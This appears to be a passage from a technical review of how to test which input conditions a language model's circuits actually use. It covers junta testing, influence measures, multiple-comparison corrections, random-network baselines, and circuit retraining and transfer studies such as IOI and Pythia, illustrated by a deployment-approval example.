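Arora and colleagues extend junta testing to functions whose inputs and outputs are real numbers. Their tester needs about (k log k)/ε queries, ignoring further logarithmic factors, which again doesn't grow with the number of variables. The tester still works if the outputs it receives have small errors. Arora and colleagues measure distance by the average size of the difference between two functions, because adding a tiny constant to a function changes its output on every input but barely changes its behaviour. Their guarantee assumes that the input variables are independent and normally distributed.

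### Where language models break the assumptions

Junta testers require that every variable can be set independently. A researcher can do this with a form that has 1,000 on-or-off lines, but sentences in ordinary text constrain one another. Mixing half of one prompt with half of another may produce a request in which the reviewer both approved the code and never saw it. Blais's guarantee also requires the variables to be statistically independent, and the approval and the banner were not independent in training. Chen, Pires and colleagues cite a tester by Bshouty that works for any distribution with about k/ε queries and samples, again ignoring logarithmic factors. This tester doesn't need statistical independence, but it still requires inputs that combine parts of others.

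The test also assumes that the same input always gives the same output, but language models often sample their answers at random. Suppose a model follows "A and B" but 1% of its answers differ between two runs of the same prompt. Over 360 rounds, this would produce between three and four false changes on average. Once the tester had found A and B, just one false change would add a third "relevant" line and lead it to reject the model, so it would almost certainly do so. Always taking the model's most likely answer removes this source of noise.

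Finally, a language model probably doesn't ignore any part of its prompt completely, so the realistic question is whether it is close to a junta. Blais (2010), in *Testing Juntas*, calls a test for this "tolerant". Such a test should accept functions within a distance ε₁ of some k-junta and reject those farther than ε₂ from all of them. Chen and Patel (2023), in *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing*, prove that the number of queries must grow faster than any polynomial in k and 1/(ε₂ − ε₁). The difficulty comes from not knowing which k variables to keep. In the deployment example, a researcher who knows the rule already knows which variables these are, and can estimate the joint influence of all the others by sampling.

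### Changes in the answer or in its probability

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. If turning on the banner lowers the probability of "deploy" from 0.95 to 0.60, "deploy" is still the most likely answer, so counting changed answers misses the effect. If the probability falls from 0.501 to 0.499, the answer changes even though the banner had almost no effect. Counting changed answers is appropriate when only the final decision matters. Measuring the probability is better for detecting partial reliance on the banner, and it needs fewer inputs because each pair gives more information than a yes or no.

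There are two common ways to average changes in probability. *Enhanced noise sensitivity, 2D directed polymers and Stochastic Heat Flow* (2025) defines one influence from absolute changes and another from squared changes. It proves that, for yes-or-no outputs, the first is twice the second and equals the probability that redrawing the condition changes the answer. When the outputs are probabilities, the ratio between the two can vary. Suppose the banner shifts the probability of "deploy" by 0.8 in one pair out of 100 and not at all in the rest. The average absolute shift is 0.008, the same as if every pair shifted by 0.008. The average squared shift is 100 times larger when only the one pair shifts, so squaring makes occasional large effects easier to notice. Reporting the largest shift as well requires no extra measurements.

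Almost any edit to a prompt moves the probabilities slightly, so the researcher needs a tolerance, preferably chosen before seeing the results. The researcher can set it by measuring the effect of edits that shouldn't matter, such as replacing a word in the banner with a synonym. If these edits change 2% of answers, a 2% change rate from the banner is no evidence that the model uses it. The researcher needs about 1,140 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% rate from a 2% background rate at the usual 5% significance level.

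Allowing a few changes also raises the number of pairs needed for an upper limit. To show that the influence is below 1%, the researcher needs about 300 pairs if none of them changes and about 470 if one does.

### Multiple comparisons

A researcher who tests 20 conditions that the circuit does not use, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each condition is tested at 0.25%. Upper limits need the same correction. For all 20 limits to hold with 95% confidence, each must be about 6/m instead of 3/m, so reaching the same limit takes twice as many pairs. With 1,000 conditions, the limit is about 10/m. Because the number of pairs needed grows slowly with the number of conditions, there is little reason to skip the correction.

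The problem is worse inside a network, where a researcher might test hundreds of heads against dozens of conditions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Because the analysis didn't correct for the number of brain regions tested, it found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper reproduces the mistake with a BERT model that had random weights and so had learned nothing. When the model was run on 300 sentences from film reviews, several directions in its internal activity correlated with whether the review was positive, at the uncorrected 5% level. The paper predicts that the standard corrections would remove these results.

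### Baselines from random networks

Correcting for multiple comparisons isn't always enough. A probe on the same random BERT also predicted sentiment with some success, because a network with random weights still passes on information about the words it receives. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends comparing a trained network with randomly initialised copies of the same design. The researcher applies the whole method to B random copies and calculates

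p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. With 100 copies it is about 0.01.

Three probing experiments each compared a trained model with 100 random copies of it. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. In the third experiment, probes on a small language model, Pythia-160m, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Its random copies kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly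 better than the random ones, so training had added some information about location.

These experiments are good evidence that guessing is too weak a baseline for probes. They don't measure how often random networks would pass a test that changes conditions in the input, but a simple calculation gives some idea. If a function assigns "deploy" or "hold" to each input by tossing a coin, every condition has an expected influence of 1/2. The approval has the same influence under "A and B", so an influence of 1/2 is weak evidence on its own. Correct outputs on all eight combinations are much stronger evidence, since a coin-tossing function would produce them with probability 1/256.

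Beating random weights is also a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges. A network that had learned to use the banner would easily pass it. A network of the same design trained to follow "A and C" would be a more informative comparison for the deployment question.

When the claim concerns a particular circuit, the baseline can be a random circuit from the same trained network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) made this comparison for six published circuits. They were more faithful than random circuits, but removing one did not always do more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. Two of the six were synthetic circuits that researchers had hard-coded into their models, and these had the ideal properties that the strictest tests check for. Of the four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed the tests that it had no unnecessary parts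 and that the behaviour was independent of the rest of the network. Another passed only the first of these tests, and the other two passed none.

Some questions remain open whatever the baseline or sample size. *The Dead Salmons* describes a tiny network that copies its one input into two internal nodes and outputs 1 if either node is on. A circuit containing either node alone reproduces the network's output perfectly. Running more inputs can't show which circuit is right, because both nodes always have the same value. But switching on either node alone while the input is off turns the output on, so the network uses both.

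## Does the circuit change when training requires more conditions?

If part of a circuit exists because the task requires a condition, networks trained on a version of the task that ignores the condition should lack that part. Researchers can test this by training new networks on both versions and comparing their circuits. Balancing the SimpleLogic training data was a partial version of this test, but it showed only how accuracy changed.

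### A gate that opens when a label repeats

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how a language model picks up a labelling scheme from examples in its prompt. Suppose the prompt labels two sentences about food "foo" and two film reviews "bar", then ends with an unlabelled sentence about a steak. The correct next label is "foo". In Qwen3-4B (about 4 billion parameters), attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, here food or film, into the label token that follows it. Heads in later layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, match the class of the last sentence against these records and copy the corresponding label.

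Qwen rarely completes this lookup when every label in the prompt is different. It gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. It can still retrieve a label that appears only once if other labels in the prompt repeat. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect duplicates by attending from each label to earlier copies of it. Other heads gather this information at the final token, where it appears along a single direction in the residual stream that Gao and Gao call the gate. A head's attention must sum to 1, so when the gate is closed, the readers put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt instead of on the labels.

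Prompts with repeated labels score about +18 along the gate direction, and matched prompts without repeats score about −21. Ablating the sixteen detector heads lowered the score for prompts with repeats to about 0, while ablating sixteen random heads changed it by less than 1. The detector accounts for only about half of the difference, and Gao and Gao do not know where the rest comes from. In a later experiment with new prompts, the same ablation lowered the score only from 18 to 13. The evidence that the gate affects the readers is stronger. Adding the gate direction to prompts without repeats shifted the readers' attention from the first token towards the matching labels, while adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect.

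To find out why such a gate would arise, Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch, with four layers and 3.4 million parameters. Each "sentence" was three words from one of eight classes, and the labels changed from prompt to prompt. In the first dataset, every prompt had a repeated label. In the second, only half of the prompts did, but looking up the matching label always gave the right answer. Repetition was therefore an irrelevant condition in both. In the third dataset, half of the prompts also had a repeated label, but when no label repeated, the correct answer was a random label that was not among the examples. Repetition was a required condition here because the lookup worked only if some label had appeared twice.

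The table combines the results for the first two datasets. The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the network gives the matching label and the highest probability it gives any other label in the prompt. A margin of 2 means the matching label is about seven times as probable as the next best label, and a margin of 9 means it is about 8,000 times as probable.

| Training data | Networks that learned the task | Margin with a repeated label | Margin without one | Accuracy of a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt |
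|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup always works | 6 of 6 | 8.8 to 10.7 | 8.8 to 10.7 | 45% to 62% |
| Lookup works only if a label repeats | 4 of 5 | 8.7 to 9.1 | 1.8 to 2.3 | 81% to 100% |

The difference in margins is unsurprising, since training on the third dataset rewarded it. The last column is more informative because it shows that all four networks that learned the third task had an internal signal for repetition, while in the other six the best direction detected repetition little better than guessing.

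A decodable signal may still have no effect on the output, so Gao and Gao also pushed the networks' activity along this direction. In one network, a push towards "no repeats" cut the margin on repeated-label prompts from 9.0 to 1.1, while a random push of the same size cut it to 5.8. The opposite push raised the margin on the other prompts from 2.3 to 8.0, while a random push lowered it to 1.8. A second network responded clearly only to the push towards "no repeats", and a third only to the opposite push. In the fourth, the effects were close to those of random pushes. The gate signal appeared in all four networks, but only three give clear evidence that it controls the answer.

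Gao and Gao suggest that pretrained models have a gate for the same reason: in ordinary text, labels that never repeat are weak evidence of a consistent scheme. The results from the small networks support this only by analogy, because the experiment did not alter Qwen's training data.

### Attending to one symbol or two

The gate experiment made the task depend on a property of the whole prompt. A simpler change is to require a second item of the same kind as the first. Han and Ghoshdastidar (*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, 2026) trained one-layer transformers to classify strings of symbols drawn from an alphabet of 50. In one task, the answer was "yes" if the string contained a target symbol. In the OR task, it was "yes" if the string contained at least one of two targets, and in the AND task, only if it contained both. The networks had to learn from examples which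 symbols were the targets.

With a single attention head, the network computes

output = β₁γ₁ + β₂γ₂ + … + β₅₀γ₅₀ − 1

where γᵢ is the share of attention on symbol i and βᵢ is the score that the output layer gives that symbol. A positive output means "yes". To detect one target, the network can give it a score of 2, give every other symbol 0, and put nearly all of its attention on the target whenever it is present. The output is then about 1 if the target is there and −1 if it isn't. The same approach works for OR, with a score of 2 for each target.

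A network with one attention head can't compute AND. The attention shares sum to 1, so the output for a string containing one copy of each target is a weighted average of the outputs for each target alone. If both of those outputs are "no", the average is also "no". Han and Ghoshdastidar therefore gave the AND networks four heads.

They also varied the order of training, keeping the total number of updates about the same. The table shows average accuracy on new strings over 50 random seeds.

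| Training schedule | One symbol | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Output, then attention, then output | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Attention, then output | 76% | 75% | 91% |
| Attention only | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| Output only | 86% | 85% | 75% |

When both layers trained together on the AND task, two of the four heads each put almost all of their attention on a different target symbol when it was present. Under the three-phase schedule, one head did this, but the second did so much more weakly. On average, the second head's attention to its preferred target exceeded its attention to the most-attended other symbol by only about 0.4, and this difference varied widely between seeds. In many runs, the second target received little more attention than symbols irrelevant to the task.

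A network can score fairly well without using the second target. If half of the strings contain both targets and string lengths vary as in this experiment, a rule that checks for only one target is right about 86% of the time. The 93% average is consistent with some networks using both targets and others relying mostly on one.

The order of training matters because, if all the output scores are equal, the output is the same wherever the attention goes, and no change in attention reduces the error. Training attention first therefore fails on the one-symbol task. On the AND task, the four heads started with larger random scores, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads already favoured a target by chance.

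The networks for the one-symbol and two-symbol tasks had different numbers of heads, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a second symbol. The comparison between training schedules is less confounded, and it shows that a task's rule doesn't determine the circuit by itself. A researcher who used only the three-phase schedule might conclude that requiring a second symbol barely changes what the network attends to.

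### Remembering the right symbol

In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) adapted a test of human working memory for transformers. The network reads a series of items such as "store, register 0, symbol 5". For each item, it must output whether the symbol matches the one in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one, and if it is "ignore", the register keeps its contents. The correct answer therefore depends on both the instruction and the register of each earlier item.

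The networks had two layers with two attention heads each, and no MLPs. A head attends more strongly to an earlier token when a vector at the current token, called the query, more closely matches a vector at the earlier token, called the key. In a network that solved the task perfectly, the keys of ignored items received only 0.4% of the second layer's attention. The queries then selected the stored item with the right register. Traylor and colleagues call the first step input gating and the second output gating.

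They measured input and output gating with minimal pairs and a narrow form of activation patching. For input gating, they changed "store" to "ignore" in the item that determined the answer and copied only the resulting keys into the original run. For output gating, they changed the register in the item being judged and copied only the query. The score is the share of cases in which the answer changed as the task's rule requires.

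In a longer paper with the same title, Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) trained networks on versions of the task that made one or both kinds of gating unnecessary. In the full task, any symbol could appear with either register and either instruction. In the other two versions, each register had its own set of symbols, so the network could identify the register from the symbol alone. One of these versions also used a separate set for the ignored symbols, so the network didn't need to read the instruction either.

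| Version | Must the network use the instruction? | Must it use the register? | Input gating | Output gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task | yes | yes | learned | learned |
| Separate symbols for each register | yes | no | learned | not learned |
| Separate symbols for ignored items too | no | no | not learned | not learned |

This is the clearest match between requirements and mechanisms in these experiments, because each kind of gating appeared only where the task required it. Failures are harder to interpret than successes because, if each register has its own symbols, changing the register creates a combination the network never saw in training. A low score could then mean that the network ignores the register, or that the unfamiliar combination disrupts it in some other way.

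Accuracy on new combinations gives some support to the first reading. When Soni and colleagues withheld 5% of the symbols from one register or the other during full training, the networks scored 99.7% on the withheld pairings. Networks from the two simpler versions scored 77.2% and 88.6% on unseen pairings, but they had also trained on fewer symbols per register, 25 instead of 49, which could explain part of the gap. In a further test, Soni and colleagues withheld 60% of the symbols, which left 35 per register, and accuracy was still 95.3%. This makes the number of symbols a less likely explanation, although 35 is still more than the 25 used in the simpler versions.

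Requiring both conditions didn't guarantee that a network would learn to gate. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 networks on the full task with different seeds. Five answered every test item correctly, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. Many of those 15 failed the gating tests, scoring as low as 49%. The best simple rule the researchers tried, answering "same" if the symbol had ever been stored in that register, is right only 80% of the time, so these networks must have learned something better.

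### Circuits that come and go during training

A network can also use different circuits at different stages of training. In *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to label an item after seeing four other items with their labels. With a single task, each item always had the same label, so the network could memorise the labels without using the examples. With several tasks, an item's label depended on the task, so the network had to infer the task from the examples.

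Accuracy rose in one step when there was only one task, but with two or more tasks it rose in three steps, and the attention patterns changed at each of them. With three tasks, the network first attended only to the item it had to label and ignored the examples. It scored 30% to 40%, about what it would get by choosing at random among that item's three possible labels. Next it attended to the labels in the examples but not to the items they belonged to, and accuracy reached about 75%. Finally it combined each item with its label and reached 100%.

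The labels alone help because they can rule out an answer. Suppose there are two tasks, and an item is "red" in one and "blue" in the other. If no label can appear twice and one of the examples is "blue", the answer must be "red". With K items, K labels and four examples, the wrong label appears among the examples with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network has to guess. The expected accuracy is

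1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

or 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Minegishi and colleagues restricted networks to this attention pattern, and their accuracy matched the formula closely.

The researchers also shuffled the labels among the examples. The correct answer depends on which label goes with which item, so shuffling should sharply reduce the accuracy of a network that uses the pairing. Instead, accuracy on shuffled examples rose as the second circuit formed. If training had stopped there, the network would have used the context but not the pairing, which is the part that identified the task with certainty.

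Factors other than the number of tasks also affect which circuits appear. With the number of tasks fixed at three, the first phase tended to disappear when there were few classes of item, and the second when there were many. Making items of the same class vary more, which makes them harder to memorise, could remove both phases. In networks with two heads per layer, different heads developed different circuits in parallel, and accuracy rose smoothly.

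*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) varied the diversity of the training data instead of the rule. The study trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each sequence came from one of K ten-state chains fixed before training. A network can predict the next state by identifying the chain and using its stored transition probabilities. It can also count which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence, a method that works even for chains not in the training set.

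Early in training, the networks predicted from how often each state had appeared overall. When K was below a first threshold, they then memorised the chains. Above it, they switched abruptly to counting transitions. Between the first threshold and a second, higher one, they counted transitions for a while and then began to memorise the chains. The counting period lasted longer as K approached the second threshold, roughly in proportion to 1/(distance from the threshold)², so halving the distance made it about four times as long. Above the second threshold, the networks kept counting.

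Gibson and colleagues measured predictions and attention patterns across many values of K and many points in training. In networks that counted transitions, the first layer attended to the previous state, and the second attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. In networks that had fully memorised the chains, the first layer also attended to the previous state, but the second spread its attention across the sequence.

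They attribute the first threshold to a race between the two circuits. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, so it forms first when there are enough chains to make memorising them slower. They attribute the second threshold to the network's limited capacity to store chains. The next state depends on the current state and the chain's probabilities for every K, so the circuit changed because a different solution became easier to learn, not because the task required a new condition.

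### Why a network may learn the shortcut first

These networks often learned something simpler before they learned the full rule. When the simpler thing is a spurious correlate, learning it can also slow learning of the rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show this mathematically in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual method of training a neural network by making many small adjustments that reduce its errors.

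Each input is a list of values, each either +1 or −1. The correct answer is "yes" if the first two values differ and "no" if they match, a rule called XOR (exclusive or). The third value is a spurious correlate that agrees with the answer except in a small share λ of cases. All other values are random.

Suppose λ is 0.1. The third value alone then predicts the answer 90% of the time, while the first or second value alone predicts it only 50% of the time, because each is useful only in combination with the other. Early training mostly strengthens features that predict the answer by themselves, so the network's reliance on the third value grows exponentially. Once the network is confidently right on most cases, those cases produce only small adjustments. They then contribute little to learning the XOR rule, and few cases contradict the shortcut of using the third value alone.

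LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks fast enough as the number of values grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% where the correlate agrees with the answer and 0% where it disagrees. This happens even when the training data would be roughly enough to learn XOR if the correlate were absent. The theorem covers two-layer networks and correlations that become nearly perfect. They also have preliminary evidence that if λ stays constant, the network eventually learns XOR too, in a separate group of neurons, while keeping the shortcut.

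This explanation doesn't predict that a network would prefer the banner in the deployment example. Approval is as simple as the banner and slightly more useful, since by itself it predicts the correct answer in 75% of training cases, compared with 74% for the banner. The explanation would apply if the network had to work out approval by comparing two facts, such as the version the reviewer signed (1 or 2) and the version submitted. Neither version number would predict approval by itself, but the banner would still match approval 98% of the time. Sreekumar and Boddeti's experiments fit this explanation, because their networks relied more on a spurious feature when the right one was harder to learn.

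### Requirement, seed, training time or difficulty?

The main objection to all these experiments is that retraining produces a different network. If a circuit changes when the task changes, the cause could be the random seed, the length of training or the difficulty of the new task rather than the new requirement.

Seeds are the easiest to control for. The researcher trains several networks on each version and checks whether the difference between versions is larger than the variation within them. Han and Ghoshdastidar used 50 seeds, and Minegishi and colleagues also plotted results from several. Gao and Gao had only ten networks that learned their tasks, but the four with a gate signal were exactly the four trained on the third dataset. If the training data made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 210. Pushing along the gate direction clearly worked in three networks, all trained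 on the third dataset, and the chance of that would be 1 in 30.

To control for training time, researchers can give each version the same number of updates, as Han and Ghoshdastidar did, or measure the circuit throughout training, as Minegishi, Gibson and their colleagues did. Measuring throughout is safer when circuits appear and disappear, because two networks at the same step may be at different stages. Gao and Gao trained most networks on the third dataset for 80,000 steps and the others for only 40,000. One network trained on the third dataset for 40,000 steps also developed the gate signal, which suggests that the extra time wasn't necessary. But in that network, pushing along the direction had little more effect than a random push. Training the comparison networks for 80,000 steps would show whether the extra time mattered.

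Soni and colleagues controlled for earlier training differently. They added a third register to the memory task, and networks trained on it from scratch averaged only 95.4% accuracy. Doubling the training time gave much the same result. Networks that had first trained on the full two-register task exceeded 95% within a few passes through the data. First training on the version with separate symbols helped much less, although it had also taught the networks the symbols and the format. With 22 seeds in each group, this is good evidence that what the networks had learned mattered, not only how long they had trained.

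Difficulty is harder to rule out, because requiring another condition usually makes a task harder. Soni and colleagues' intermediate version of the task required the instruction but not the register, and the networks learned input gating but not output gating. A general effect of difficulty wouldn't explain why input gating in particular appeared.

Gao and Gao's third dataset had a related problem because the correct label was unpredictable in half of the prompts. A useful control would make the same share of answers unpredictable, but choose those prompts regardless of whether a label repeats. This would keep the data equally noisy while making repetition irrelevant again. If the gate still appeared, noise would explain it better than the requirement would.

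For the deployment task, a researcher could match difficulty almost exactly by training some networks on "A and B" (tests and approval) and others on "A and C" (tests and banner), with all three conditions varying independently. The two rules have the same form and the same share of "deploy" answers, and the approval and banner lines could use the same wording apart from their names. Over several seeds, the first group should learn to depend on the approval and the second on the banner.

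## Does a circuit found on one version of a task explain another?

Retraining changes the network along with the task, whereas a transfer test keeps the network fixed. The researcher finds a circuit on one version of a task, ablates everything outside it, and runs what remains on another version. In the deployment example, the circuit could be found on requests with the banner on and then run on requests with the banner off. If the circuit still behaves like the full network, the same mechanism may handle both versions. If it doesn't, it may lack something that only the second version needs.

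### When both names repeat

The best-studied case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John is the subject, and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name.

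Five kinds of attention head carry this out. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first, which marks the name as a repeat. Two other kinds work together to detect the repeat. A previous-token head copies "John" onto the word that follows its first appearance, and an induction head at the second "John" attends to that copy. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then pass the result to the final token, where they turn the name-mover heads' attention away from John. The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, which is now Mary.

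In these prompts, the name that appears once always belongs to the person who isn't giving the drink, so the original data can't show which of the two facts the model uses. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) separates them. The DoubleIO prompts insert a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names appear twice. The TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary, so her name appears three times. On DoubleIO, the algorithm discards both names and has no name left to output. On TripleIO, Nainani and colleagues expected it to suppress Mary, the most repeated name, and answer "John".

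The table gives the average logit difference between the right and wrong names over 200 prompts per version. A difference of 2.12 means the right name is about eight times as probable as the wrong one.

| Version | Full model | Original circuit | Original circuit ÷ full model | New circuit for this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 |
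| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 |

The model still scored the right name above the wrong one on both variants, though by a smaller margin. The original circuit did much better than the model. A faithful circuit has to reproduce the model's weaknesses too, so this was poor transfer, though it would have looked excellent if the circuit had been scored only on right answers.

Nainani and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the ablation. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the activity on every other path with an average. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the final token through the duplicate-token and induction heads. After the ablation, those heads therefore detect only John's repetition, and the circuit suppresses "John" however often "Mary" appears. One S-inhibition head divided its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary"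 in the full model, but gave "John" more than twice as much in the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second appearance of the subject.

They then searched for a new circuit on each variant. Both new circuits contained the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus ten connections for each extra "Mary". The added connections let the heads detect that "Mary" also repeats. This weakens the circuit's preference for the right answer and brings its behavior closer to the model's.

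The heads were the same on all three versions, but "discard the repeated name" can't fully explain the result, because the model has to favour one repeated name over another. How it does so is only partly clear. Two S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which favours Mary. The model and the DoubleIO circuit both did better when the right name came first, and one of the two main previous-token heads that Wang and colleagues identified attends mostly to whichever name came first. The strength of the model's preference therefore depends partly on name order, which is irrelevant to who receives the drink.

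### The same rule with rarer words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the rule fixed and varied how common the words were. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractor words and then the first five words again. The right answer is the target, because it followed those five words the first time. Word frequency doesn't change the answer, so it is an irrelevant condition. The researchers used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, because Pythia's training text is public and they could count the words in it.

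They sorted words into four frequency bands, matched the bands for word length, and added a fifth condition that drew from all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each model and condition, they generated three datasets and searched for a circuit on each, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time by replacing each connection's activity with activity from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If the output barely changes, ACDC drops the connection.

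The four larger models solved the task at least 92.9% of the time. Their circuits contained about 3% to 12% of all connections on average and kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing only the circuit reduced accuracy to almost zero.

At first sight the circuits seemed specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were consistently bigger. Circuits from the same condition also overlapped slightly more than circuits from different conditions, where overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The transfer tests gave a different picture:

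| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from different conditions shared just over a third of their connections, yet each worked almost as well on the other's inputs as on its own. Two circuits from the same condition shared only slightly more, so much of the structural variation comes from the circuit search. When several connections can do the same job, ACDC keeps some and drops others, and small differences between datasets can determine which it keeps. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five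 conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

In a second check that didn't rely on the discovered circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the final token's activity from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time. Copying between prompts from the same band succeeded at the same rate, to within 0.4 percentage points.

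They also removed the ten distractors, which shortened the prompt without changing the rule. In Pythia-160m, the circuit found on standard prompts scored 92.4% on those prompts and 88.9% on the short ones. The circuit found on short prompts scored 82.7% on short prompts and 80.4% on standard ones. On average, a circuit kept 96.7% of its accuracy on the other version, although the two circuits overlapped by only 53.9%.

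Another variant did change the rule, by putting the target before the five words instead of after them. Pythia-160m never gave the right answer, and 94.2% of the time it named the word that had followed the five words. This left no successful behaviour to find a circuit for, but the errors are good evidence that the model copies whatever followed the sequence earlier.

The result of a transfer test also depends on which connections the researcher keeps active. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, including connections the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4b, the connections that all five conditions shared scored 12% alone and 97% when the researchers also kept every other outgoing connection from the same components. A circuit can therefore seem to transfer because of connections that aren't in it.

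### A control with two different rules

High transfer means only that the test found no difference between the mechanisms. They may be the same, or the test may be unable to tell them apart. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore ran their method on networks where they had independent reason to expect two mechanisms.

1. They designed a task in which each prompt has a cue, six different tokens and a query that repeats one of the six. Under one cue, the right answer is the token that followed the query's earlier appearance. Under the other, the network must ignore the six tokens and answer from a fixed table that pairs every token with another, which it has to memorise in training. Two prompts can differ only in the cue and have different right answers.
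2. They trained ten small transformers, identical except for the random seed. Seven learned both rules, with at least 99% accuracy on each.
3. Before looking for circuits, they ablated all the attention heads in three of the four layers, and separately all the MLPs in those layers. To pass, a network had to lose at least 50 percentage points on one rule and at most 10 on the other, with the opposite pattern for the other ablation. Six networks passed. In one of them, ablating attention cut accuracy on the copying rule from 100% to 0% and left the memorised rule at 100%. Ablating the MLPs cut the memorised rule to 20% and left copying at 99%.
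4. They searched for circuits in these six networks with the same method as before, and fixed in advance what would count as detecting a difference.

All six networks met the criteria. Circuits found on different samples of the same rule overlapped by 78.9% and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21.1%, compared with about 14% expected from their sizes alone. Their accuracy on the other rule averaged 58%, where guessing would give 50% because the scoring compared only the two rules' answers.

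The main measure is transfer efficiency. To calculate it, the researchers start with the connections that all conditions share, add connections from one condition's circuit, and divide the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions by the gain on that condition. A value of 1 means the additions help the other conditions as much, on average, as their own, and 0 means they help only their own. Transfer efficiency averaged −0.06 between the two rules, so adding connections from one rule's circuit slightly reduced accuracy on the other. Between word frequencies, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.97.

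The word-frequency calculation seems to have added the whole rest of the circuit to the shared connections, although the paper describes the added connections as unique to one condition. In every model, the reported gain equals the full difference between the shared connections and the complete circuit. The rest of the circuit includes other connections that several conditions share, and high transfer is less surprising for those. The accuracy of whole circuits on other conditions still supports the same conclusion.

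The control shows that the method can distinguish copying through attention from recall through MLPs, which are among the most different mechanisms in a transformer. The seventh network failed the ablation check because its memorised rule also used attention. Excluding that network was reasonable, since nobody had independently confirmed that its two rules used different components, but it removed the hardest case. A deployment model would present the same difficulty, because attention heads would probably carry both the approval and the banner. A closer control would be a network trained to follow "A and B" for some ticket numbers and "A and C" for others.

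### Small effects and shared parts

The word-frequency circuits did have a small but statistically significant advantage on their own condition in all five models, ranging from 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, which fills the removed connections with activity from corrupted prompts. When they used zeros instead, the advantage disappeared, but the three largest models then scored below 0.4%, so there was almost no accuracy left to compare. When they used averages, the advantage was not significant in any model, but it grew to between 4.8 and 6.9 points in the three largest. These checks don't rule out that word frequency slightly changes the mechanism.

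Repeating the study with subject–verb agreement gave a similar result. Each model had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Across the three bands with matched word lengths, circuits had an advantage of 0.2 to 1.9 points on the band they were found on. After correction for multiple tests, this advantage was significant in only one model, Pythia-410m.

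The main experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. In the deployment example, swapping "A and B" for "A and C" would change accuracy by only about one point on test inputs that resembled the training data, which is too small a difference for such a test to detect reliably. The same test would easily detect the difference if the approval and the banner varied independently.

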